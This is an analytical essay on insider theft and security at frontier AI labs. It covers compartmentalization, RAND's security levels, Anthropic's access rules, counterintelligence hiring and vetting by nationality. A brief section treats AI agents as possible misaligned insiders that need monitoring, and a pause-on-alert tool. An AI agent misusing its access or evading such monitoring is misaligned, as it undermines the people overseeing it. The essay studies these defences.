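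Drug companies give each candidate drug a project code, so an outside laboratory can test a numbered sample without learning which disease the drug treats. In a blinded trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug. A small committee of independent experts may see the results by group, to check whether the drug is harming patients. Blinding is meant to keep people's expectations from distorting the results, but it also means that hardly anyone has early results to sell.

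Even when few people have access to confidential information, one of them may leak it. Sidney Gilman, a neurologist, chaired the safety committee for an Alzheimer's drug, and the drug's developers gave him the final results early so that he could present them at a conference. In July 2008 he passed them to Mathew Martoma, a hedge-fund trader. Prosecutors put the fund's profits and avoided losses at about $275 million.

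US rules also require drug makers to keep a record of every batch, naming the people who performed and checked each significant step. Someone who fills vials has no reason to see how colleagues grow the cells, so companies give production workers only the pages they need. Process scientists need much more, and they can share their access with others. Xanthe Lam, for example, lent her Genentech login to a former colleague.

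### Open inside, closed outside

Some quantitative funds, which trade on computer models, share research freely among their own staff. Renaissance Technologies, founded by the mathematician Jim Simons, reportedly let its researchers see one another's work and most of the code behind its main fund, Medallion. It used strict confidentiality terms to guard this from outsiders. Medallion also stopped accepting outside investors, so the people who knew its methods had their own money in it and would have reduced their own returns by leaking them.

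Openness suited the research because Medallion ran as a single model, and a new forecast was useful only if it added something to the existing ones. Openness can also help with security, because colleagues who read one another's models might notice sooner if someone passed off copied forecasts as new, as Jian Wu allegedly did at Two Sigma. But it didn't keep everyone loyal. Renaissance sued two former researchers who had gone to Millennium, the hedge fund that Jane Street sued about twenty years later.

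The best-known argument over compartments took place in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted each person to know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else." Most of the project's workers learned what they had been making only after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. J. Robert Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, and he persuaded Groves to make an exception and let scientists there discuss any part of the design. A weekly colloquium kept them informed about the whole project. Groves disliked it but let it continue, and the army fenced the site, censored the mail and restricted travel.

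The physicist Richard Feynman later described the harm compartments had done elsewhere. Workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were storing enriched uranium in dangerous amounts because nobody had told them that enough of it in one place could start a chain reaction. Los Alamos sent Feynman to explain. He saw a similar problem at Los Alamos itself, where young soldiers ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers were for. By his account, they finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them about the bomb, they finished nine in three months, which was nine times as fast. Part of the gain came from learning to run several problems at once, but Feynman thought knowing the purpose had made them look for better methods.

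Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who attended the colloquium, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Stricter compartments might not have prevented this, because Fuchs worked on the theory of that bomb and needed to know much of what he gave away. He had already passed on secrets while working on uranium separation in New York under Groves's rules.

### What AI labs have closed off

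AI researchers have practical reasons to want access to nearly everything. When a training run goes wrong, the cause may be the data, the code, the chips or the training method, and an engineer may have to check them all. Records of failed experiments save colleagues from repeating them, which matters when one experiment can occupy thousands of chips. Safety researchers often need more access than product engineers. To learn how a model arrives at an answer, they examine the numbers that pass through the network as it runs. They also remove a model's safeguards to find out what a thief could do with it.

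OpenAI has narrowed this access. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported on a practice called tenting, which limits knowledge of a project to people on a list. Staff who developed o1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering, had to check that a colleague was in the "tent" before discussing the model in shared parts of the office. The company also moved some technology onto computers with no outside connection and began checking fingerprints at certain doors.

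OpenAI reportedly sped up these changes after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that OpenAI suspected had learned from the answers of OpenAI's models. A tent does not prevent that kind of copying, since any customer can collect answers. A tent's secrecy also depends on where its members talk, because a hidden recorder picks up whatever people discuss in the room. Prosecutors say that Abdulrahman Alfozan recorded dozens of OpenAI meetings he did not attend.

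The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back some "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and had made approval to publish harder to get. Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it, so Google had reason to regret its earlier openness. But delaying publication does not restrict access inside the company. It would not have stopped Linwei Ding, whose job let him open the documents he copied, and it lengthens the time that an unpublished method is worth stealing.

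### RAND's five security levels

RAND's study of model weights describes five security levels, each of which includes the controls of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main additions that affect staff |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Only the access a job requires, and a log of who used it |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, a log of all sensitive uses, regular security training |
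| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by more than one person, an insider-threat program, software that lets staff use weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Occasional integrity tests of employees, no personal devices near the weights, logs protected by hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone with physical access, a completely isolated network for weights not in production |

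RAND's security levels address insiders only from SL3, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. At SL3, RAND also recommends tests in which hired attackers act as malicious employees, and two independent layers of security, so that one failure does not expose the weights. It recommends four layers at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach.

The specialists whom RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said that a lab could not protect them without cutting the number drastically, for instance to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or too costly. To see why the number matters, suppose that each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year, and that their decisions are independent. If *n* people have access, the chance of at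 least one theft is:

*1 − 0.999ⁿ*

If each person with access independently had a 0.1% chance of misusing it, the chance that at least one would do so is about 2% for 20 people and 63% for 1,000. Nobody knows the real rate, and the calculation ignores how closely a lab watches each person. Peter Williams belonged to a small group with full access to Trenchant's tools, but nobody was checking him.

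RAND proposes getting around the disagreement by letting most people use the weights through restricted software. A researcher could ask a server to run a prompt and return the values the network computes internally, or to retrain the model and store the new version, but could not download the weights. The software would have to limit how much data it returns, or an insider might copy the weights a piece at a time.

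The security levels are designed to protect model weights. A lab that met SL3 could still lose its training methods, or documents like the ones Ding copied, because far more people need to read those than need access to the weights.

### Anthropic's rules for insiders

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a two-person rule for access to model weights. An employee must verify their identity with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Because a second person must approve, an attacker who takes over one account can't reach the weights with that account alone, and a dishonest employee has to deceive or recruit a colleague.

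Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is not designed to stop the employees best placed to steal model weights. It is meant to protect against "basic" insiders, but not "sophisticated" ones or anyone working for a foreign state. Anthropic defines the two labels by access rather than skill. A basic insider has no access to systems that process weights, while a sophisticated insider has permanent access or can request it for a limited time. The standard therefore isn't meant to stop theft by anyone who reaches the weights under the two-person rule. The rule still makes theft harder for them, but Anthropic did not claim that its protections would be enough.

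The exclusion was narrower until 14 May 2025, about a week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model under the standard. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of people using a model without safeguards to make weapons. It thought jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, were more likely to cause this than theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. This argument is reasonable if a thief would keep the weights private, as a government or competitor probably would. It is much weaker if the thief might publish them, because one theft would then give everyone access to a model without safeguards.

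Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. It no longer specifies which attackers ASL-3 covers, but the company promises to maintain protections at least as strong. The policy also recommends much stricter industry-wide rules once AI can replace a lab's research staff or dramatically speed up progress. Developers should then be able to show that even malicious employees with the highest access could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. The controls would apply to everyone, "up to and including the company's CEO."

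Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. At that stage, it plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, including suspicious behavior by employees and AI systems. The plan also includes ambitious research projects on defending against the best-resourced attackers. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it had launched these projects.

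Outside readers have disagreed about how much of this binds the company. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a commitment to pursue the goals in Anthropic's public safety roadmap. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed the attention to insiders but called the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments." He was reviewing the February version, but the policy still separates the company's plans from its recommendations for the industry. His description is fair for controls on the most privileged employees.

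Since July, Anthropic has also been sharing its internal risk reports less widely. All staff with "regular clearance," apparently an internal status, used to receive the full text. Now the company promises the full text to at least 200 employees and gives other staff with that clearance a version with minimal redactions. It says some information is too sensitive to share so widely, especially as the company grows. The change weakens a safeguard, because Anthropic relies partly on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version leaves out something important.

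Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company has reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access, which does not need a fresh request each time, to systems that contain weights or customer data. It does not give the numbers. Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, and the company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The post does not address whether Anthropic now aims to stop insiders who can request access to the weights.

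### Where outsiders place the labs

Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, while some were much further behind. She stressed that the labs had not published their levels. She co-leads a task force of about 40 people from across the industry who want to make SL5 possible. She also said researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights. SL2 does not allow this, so her estimate may have been generous.

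A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of labs' internal models, put frontier companies at roughly SL3. Much of its evidence comes from Anthropic's own reports. Anthropic allows only approved programs to run on its computers, which is an SL4 measure. It also limits outgoing data, but it does this through its network, while SL4 requires limits in hardware. There is less public information about OpenAI.

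The essay also lists recent lapses at Anthropic. In March 2026, an error in its publishing system revealed the Mythos Preview model early, and later that month the company accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April, an unauthorized group reportedly reached Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given a contractor. None of these incidents is known to have exposed weights. The contractor case is the most relevant to insider risk because Anthropic had trusted someone with access and lost control of how it was used.

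A rating based on company documents and news reports can't show whether the controls work. The evidence for the SL3 rating is also stronger for criminal hackers than for insiders. RAND's definition of SL3 requires a lab to be able to stop disgruntled employees, but Anthropic's 2025 standard did not cover those who could access the weights.

### AI agents with staff access

Labs also give access to AI agents, which write code and run experiments inside their systems. Martin and Mercer suggest that their definition of an insider works for AI if "entity" replaces "person." *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reports that most US government insider-risk rules still refer to people. It proposes that agencies test models in the settings where they will work, monitor them continuously, and withdraw their access when they show specified warning signs. This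 resembles the continuous vetting of cleared staff, except that a company can run thousands of copies of a model with the same flaw and can record an agent's actions far more completely than a person's. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's new tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pause the model if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Agents also complicate need-to-know for people, because an employee may be able to use an agent with wider access to get information from files he cannot open himself.

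### Does secrecy slow research?

Thiergart argued that the extreme compartmentalization of secret government programs would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. Leo Szilard, a Manhattan Project physicist, similarly claimed after the war that compartments had delayed the bomb by about 18 months. Groves thought they had kept scientists focused on their own work. Neither claim can be tested, and Szilard had often clashed with Groves, but the uranium at Oak Ridge is a clear example of harm from compartmentalization.

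Some secret projects have nevertheless moved fast. Skunk Works, a division of the aircraft maker Lockheed, flew its first stealth demonstrator in December 1977, about 20 months after winning the contract. Its successor, the F-117, flew in 1981, and the government kept it secret until 1988. Lockheed used a small team and kept the designers close to the workshop. Los Alamos and Renaissance also let people working on the same problem talk freely while keeping outsiders away. Secrecy may still have slowed these teams, but their successes suggest that where a company draws the boundary matters a great deal.

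Access limits are least burdensome for model weights, because most researchers can do their work through restricted software. A lab still has to pay for the software, and staff have to wait for approvals. Anthropic has accepted larger delays for other safety work. It postponed its newest model to strengthen safeguards against unauthorized hacking, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

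Training methods are hard to protect by limiting who knows them, because people must know them to use them. Lockheed's Skunk Works could keep its team small, but a frontier model needs many specialists whose work affects one another's. Limiting access to the people working on a particular model would probably slow research less than preventing those who prepare its data and those who train it from sharing information.

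## Who is hired and how they are vetted

A lab that has to share its training methods with hundreds of researchers depends on them to keep the methods secret. The labs' workforce is international, but it is much less clear that young or foreign employees are more likely to steal. Some people nonetheless think AI labs are badly placed to rely on their staff's secrecy, because the staff are young and many come from abroad. After Abdulrahman Alfozan was arrested for allegedly bugging an OpenAI meeting room, *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) described a "fierce debate" about Silicon Valley's international workforce. Some Trump administration officials regard Chinese nationals at AI companies as a national security weakness, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*.

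### Where AI researchers come from

The best figures on researchers' origins come from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives. MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, used the country of each author's first degree as a rough guide to origin for the 2019 and 2022 conferences. The Economist did the same with 600 papers from December 2025. The table covers only authors who worked at US institutions.

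| Conference | First degree in the US | First degree in China | First degree elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 31% | 27% | 42% |
| 2022 | 37% | 38% | 25% |
| 2025 | About 35% | About 35% | About 30% |

The 2019 figures are from Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), and the 2022 figures are from MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) and The Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition*. In all three years, about two-thirds of the authors had earned their first degree abroad. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, similarly estimated that roughly 70% of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026).

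These figures classify people by where they earned their first degree, which may not match their citizenship. Someone who studied in Beijing may be an American citizen by now, and someone who moved from India at 18 counts as American. The figures may also represent frontier lab staff poorly, because many conference authors are academics and the labs publish less than they used to. The Economist traced 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. That list includes marketing and design staff, so the share among researchers may be higher. On a leaked list of researchers at Meta's "superintelligence lab," half were described as being from China.

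American universities supply many of these people. Non-citizens earn nearly half of the AI-relevant PhDs awarded in the United States, according to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025). However, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year.

Evidence about age is much weaker. According to figures from the data firm Digital Science, cited by The Economist, students make up about 30% of active AI researchers in the West and 47% in China, but students are not lab staff. The labs themselves are young. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so nobody can have worked there for 27 years, as Xanthe Lam had at Genentech when she began helping a competitor.

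### Eight insiders

The table gives each person's age and length of service at their first known offense. Several ages are calculated from the age reported at arrest or sentencing.

| Insider | Age | Years with employer | Position | Nationality | Apparent motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jérôme Kerviel, Société Générale | 28 | 5 | Junior trader | French | Bonus and standing |
| Sergey Aleynikov, Goldman Sachs | 39 | 2 | Programmer | American, born in Russia | A better-paid job |
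| Samarth Agrawal, Société Générale | About 25 | 2 | Trader | Indian | A job and a share of profits |
| Yu Xue, GSK | About 41 | 6 | Scientist | Chinese American | A stake in a start-up |
| Greg Chung, Rockwell and Boeing | About 43 | 6 | Engineer | American, born in China | Loyalty to China |
| Peter Williams, Trenchant | About 35 | 6 | Manager, later general manager | Australian | Money |
| Linwei Ding, Google | About 36 | 3 | Software engineer | Chinese | His own company |
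| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI (alleged) | 35 | 1 | Engineering lead | Saudi, with US permanent residence | Disputed |

Only two of these people were under 30, and both were traders. The group's median age is about 35, compared with about 42 for American workers, but that may only reflect who holds jobs with access to code and research. Age at conviction is a poor guide to when people start offending. Chung was in his seventies when a judge convicted him, but in his early forties when he first wrote to Harbin. In the US Secret Service and CERT study of computer sabotage, the offenders ranged in age from 17 to 60.

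All eight had been with their employer for more than a year, and half for five years or more. This fits Martin and Mercer's finding that most known insiders turned harmful after joining. Nothing in the accounts of these cases suggests that better vetting at hiring would have stopped any of them.

Seven of the eight people in the table worked at least partly in the United States, and none of the seven was born there. But these cases are not a random sample. They are well known because prosecutors publicized them, and economic espionage by definition requires a foreign beneficiary. They also come from fields, such as quantitative finance and antibody research, that employ many immigrants, and nobody has counted the colleagues who stole nothing. Two of the seven, Aleynikov and Agrawal, took code for the benefit of American firms, so their birthplaces had nothing to do with the thefts.

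Foreign-born people are overrepresented among offenders in larger counts. Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, identified 1,485 people who committed espionage or related crimes in the United States between 1990 and 2019. About 60% of them were born abroad, while immigrants were roughly an eighth of the population. His definition is broad and includes illegal exports of arms and technology, and any such count depends on where investigators look. Still, his count is the best statistical support for the view that origin matters. The crime is also rare, with about 30 foreign-born offenders a year out of more than 30 million immigrants. Some of the most damaging American spies, such as Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI, were born in the United States and held high clearances.

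### What each sector checks

Defense has the most thorough vetting, and the US government generally gives security clearances only to citizens. A non-citizen with a rare skill can sometimes get a limited authorization, but not for Top Secret material. The citizenship rule does not cover all sensitive work. Williams, for example, was an Australian who ran a unit of an American contractor whose tools were sensitive but unclassified.

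Checks in finance are less thorough, but they follow people from job to job. American brokerage firms must fingerprint most of their staff and send the prints to the FBI. Traders and salespeople register with the industry's regulator and disclose past jobs, arrests and disciplinary findings. When one of them leaves, the firm has 30 days to file a form giving the reason. Since 2017, people who design trading algorithms have had to register too. In Britain, a bank hiring for certain senior or sensitive posts must get references covering the previous six years. The old employer must report misconduct, and must correct the reference if it later discovers something serious.

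Drug companies vet people mainly to keep data honest and drugs safely handled. They may not use anyone whom the Food and Drug Administration has banned from the industry after a drug-related conviction, and they must screen staff who handle controlled drugs, but these rules have little to do with protecting secrets.

AI labs have no equivalent of these systems and rely mainly on ordinary commercial checks of identity, past jobs, degrees and criminal records. A lab that catches a departing engineer with its code has little incentive to tell the next employer, because a former employee can sue over a damaging reference. A rule like the British one would make it harder for the lab to withhold that information.

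Mandatory references would also give employers a lot of power. When OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October 2026 for mishandling information, the two sides disagreed about what had happened, and a mandatory reference would have given every other lab OpenAI's version. Employees would need a way to contest the record.

### What the law allows

Most American employers cannot choose to hire only citizens. The Immigration and Nationality Act bars them from rejecting citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and most people who recently became permanent residents because of their citizenship status, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. The act does not protect people on temporary work visas in the same way, so a lab may refuse to sponsor visas, although some courts let non-citizens sue under an older civil rights law. A separate law forbids discrimination by national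 origin, so a lab could not legally reject Chinese-born applicants as a group, whatever their citizenship.

Export rules, by contrast, can restrict what foreign employees work on. If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the government treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's country, and the company may need a license first. According to Just Security, each application covers one person, and the employee must stay away from the controlled work until the license arrives. Technical data on weapons falls under stricter rules, and the government's policy is to refuse licenses to share it with Chinese nationals.

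Companies have got into trouble by confusing the two sets of rules. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department accused it of demanding extra documents from some non-citizens for its export checks. The department also sued SpaceX that year, alleging that it turned away refugees and people with asylum, whom export law treats like citizens. It dropped the case in February 2025.

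Neither set of rules would have helped OpenAI with Alfozan. Metz and Mekelburg reported that he had held a green card since 2020, and deemed-export rules don't apply to permanent residents. Discrimination law would probably have barred the company from rejecting him for not being a citizen.

State privacy law also makes vetting harder. In California, an employer that pays an outside firm to investigate an applicant's background must disclose the inquiry, get written permission and let the applicant ask for a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company would not want a suspect to read its counterintelligence assessment. But the requirements also protect innocent applicants, who may be the only people able to notice that investigators have confused them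 with someone else.

### New rules and new staff in 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign staff's access to them. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation. Just Security relays a report that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected.

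A week before that letter, a presidential memorandum took a more useful approach. It directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies protect their most advanced models, including by helping to vet staff. This could avoid part of the California problem, because an agency could keep the sensitive intelligence and give the lab only a recommendation. But the lab would then have to act on a judgment that neither it nor the employee could examine.

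Labs have meanwhile been hiring counterintelligence staff. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, cited figures from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs showing that by mid-November Anthropic had hired 33 people for this work in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI had hired 22, up from nine. Most of the salaries were between $200,000 and $500,000. These are small numbers of hires for companies with thousands of staff. OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*.

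Employee training covers what happens after people join. In one scenario that OpenAI uses, a spy who always brings a child to a playground makes small talk with an employee there and asks about work. Mint reports that the company also tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office, to wipe whiteboards clean, and to beware of agents who offer sex or romance. This training suits the evidence better than stricter hiring checks would, because it is aimed at people who were honest when they were hired.

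### Five thieves among 5,000 staff

Any attempt to pick out disloyal employees runs into the fact that there are very few of them. Suppose that a lab has 5,000 staff, of whom five would steal from it, and that it has a screening method that catches 80% of thieves and wrongly flags 5% of honest people. The results would be:

*Thieves flagged: 0.80 × 5 = 4*

*Honest staff flagged: 0.05 × 4,995 ≈ 250*

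Only four of about 254 flagged people are thieves, or one in 63. For even half of the flags to be correct, the lab would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.08%, and no known way of judging character is that accurate.

In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council considered a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 employees that included ten spies. A polygraph test set to catch eight of the spies would also fail almost 1,600 innocent people. If the test were lenient enough that only about 40 innocent people failed, eight of the ten spies would pass. The council concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate for screening staff in general, but thought they had some value in investigating a specific event.

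A second, independent check on the people who failed the first one helps a great deal. If it is equally accurate, about three thieves and a dozen honest people will fail both. But checks are rarely independent, because someone with a clean record tends to pass all of them. The 80% figure is also too high for a check at hiring. If only one of the five thieves already intends to steal when he joins, the check will catch fewer than one on average.

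Screening can still be useful when most of the people it flags are honest, but a flag should lead to a small step, such as a conversation or a look at the access logs, rather than automatic dismissal.

### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, which gave priority to cases of trade secret theft and espionage that benefited China. It grew to include cases against university scientists accused of hiding Chinese funding or jobs on grant applications, often without any allegation that they had stolen anything.

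In one of its serious cases, Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, invited a Chinese-born engineer at GE Aviation to lecture in Nanjing and then pressed him for designs of a fan blade. A jury convicted Xu in 2021, and he was sentenced to 20 years in prison. Officials worry about similar attempts to recruit Chinese-born engineers at AI labs.

Other prosecutions failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2022, a year after his arrest. In December 2021, *MIT Technology Review* counted 77 cases with about 150 defendants, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Only about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, partly because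 many were in China and out of reach.

The department ended the program in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said he had found no sign that prejudice had influenced decisions, but that grouping the cases under one name had created a harmful perception of bias. The department could still prosecute Chinese espionage, and its later cases include the prosecution of Ding.

Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey of university researchers in which 42% of those who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government. For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie, Xihong Lin and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 academics of Chinese descent and found that 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the US. People with strong feelings are more likely to answer surveys like these, so the true shares may be lower.

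Researchers' actions have been less dramatic than their survey answers. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 Chinese-origin researchers who had worked at US institutions in 2019 and presented at NeurIPS that year. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions and only ten had moved to Chinese ones. But these researchers had already settled in the US. The Economist found that among Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad, the share who had returned to China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. Better jobs in China probably explain much of that rise, but nobody has separated their effect from that of the prosecutions.

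### Screening by nationality

There is a serious case for treating nationality as a risk factor. China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work. An employee whose parents live there can be pressured in ways a colleague from Ohio cannot, however loyal the employee may be. Chinese agencies run programs that pay experts to bring their knowledge home, and Ding applied to one. The US government already considers foreign relatives and contacts when it decides whether to grant security clearances. A foreign state needs to succeed only once to copy a model's weights, so a lab might reasonably accept wrongly excluding many people to prevent it.

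Excluding foreign nationals would, however, wrongly exclude a very large number of people. Suppose that 2,000 of the lab's 5,000 staff are foreign nationals, and that each is three times as likely to steal as an American. Excluding all of them would remove about 3.3 of the five thieves and nearly 2,000 honest people, or about 600 honest people per thief. The imperfect screen described earlier wrongly flagged 62 people per thief, and they were not fired. Even if foreign staff were ten times as likely to steal, excluding them would remove about 460 honest people per thief.

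It would also miss some of the insiders in the table, because Chung and Aleynikov were American citizens. A milder rule that exempted permanent residents and citizens of close allies would have missed Williams and Alfozan too. A rule strict enough to catch Chung would have to consider ancestry, which is illegal, and it would cover millions of Americans.

Excluding people can also send their skills to the country the rule is meant to guard against. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors restraint in foreign policy, calls nationality-based exclusion "strategic self-harm" and argues for tight controls on a few sensitive fields instead. The best-known precedent is Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology. The US government withdrew his clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties, held him for years under partial house arrest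 and let him leave for China in 1955, where he went on to lead the missile program. In April 2026 Katrina Mulligan, who holds a senior national security post at OpenAI, argued that foreign AI workers should be able to become citizens faster. Citizenship would make vetting easier, because the government could then grant them clearances, but it would not make anyone more loyal.

Just Security proposes to vet people according to the harm they could do, and to judge them by their contacts and conduct. Most staff would only have their immigration status checked and their names compared with government watch lists. Those who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would answer questions about regular travel, business ties and continuing contact with certain governments. The few who can move raw weights would go through something close to a security clearance, with continuous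 vetting.

Such questions are relevant to some of these cases. Alfozan had made 20 trips to Saudi Arabia in five years, according to his lawyers, and Ding spent a winter in China working for another company. But many honest people visit their parents abroad four times a year, and an employee with something to hide can lie. The questions would not have helped with Williams, who dealt with his Russian buyer under a false name.

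The great advantage of grading is that it keeps the number of false alarms small. If 50 people can move raw weights, a check that wrongly flags 5% of them produces two or three false alarms, few enough for a lab to investigate each one properly. At the rate assumed above, the chance that this group includes a thief is only about one in 20, but that thief could do more damage than one elsewhere in the lab.

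Training methods are harder to cover this way. Former employees told reporters that anyone at OpenAI with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. As long as that remains true, most of the technical staff need closer vetting, which again produces hundreds of false alarms.
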